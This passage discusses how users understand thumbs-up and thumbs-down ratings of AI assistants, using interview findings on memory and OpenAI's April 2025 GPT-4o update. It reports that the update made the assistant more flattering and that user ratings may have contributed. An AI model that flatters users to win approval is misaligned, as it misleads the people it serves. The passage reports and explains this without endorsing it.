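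The interviews about memory are only indirect evidence of how users understand ratings. Some participants thought an assistant remembered them by training on their chats. A person who believes that might also expect a thumbs-down to teach the assistant about her in particular.

Even a user who read every notice wouldn't learn what became of her own rating. In April 2025, OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had given too little information. Users noticed within days that the assistant had become more flattering. They learned only from OpenAI's published explanation that their own thumbs-up ratings might have contributed to the change.
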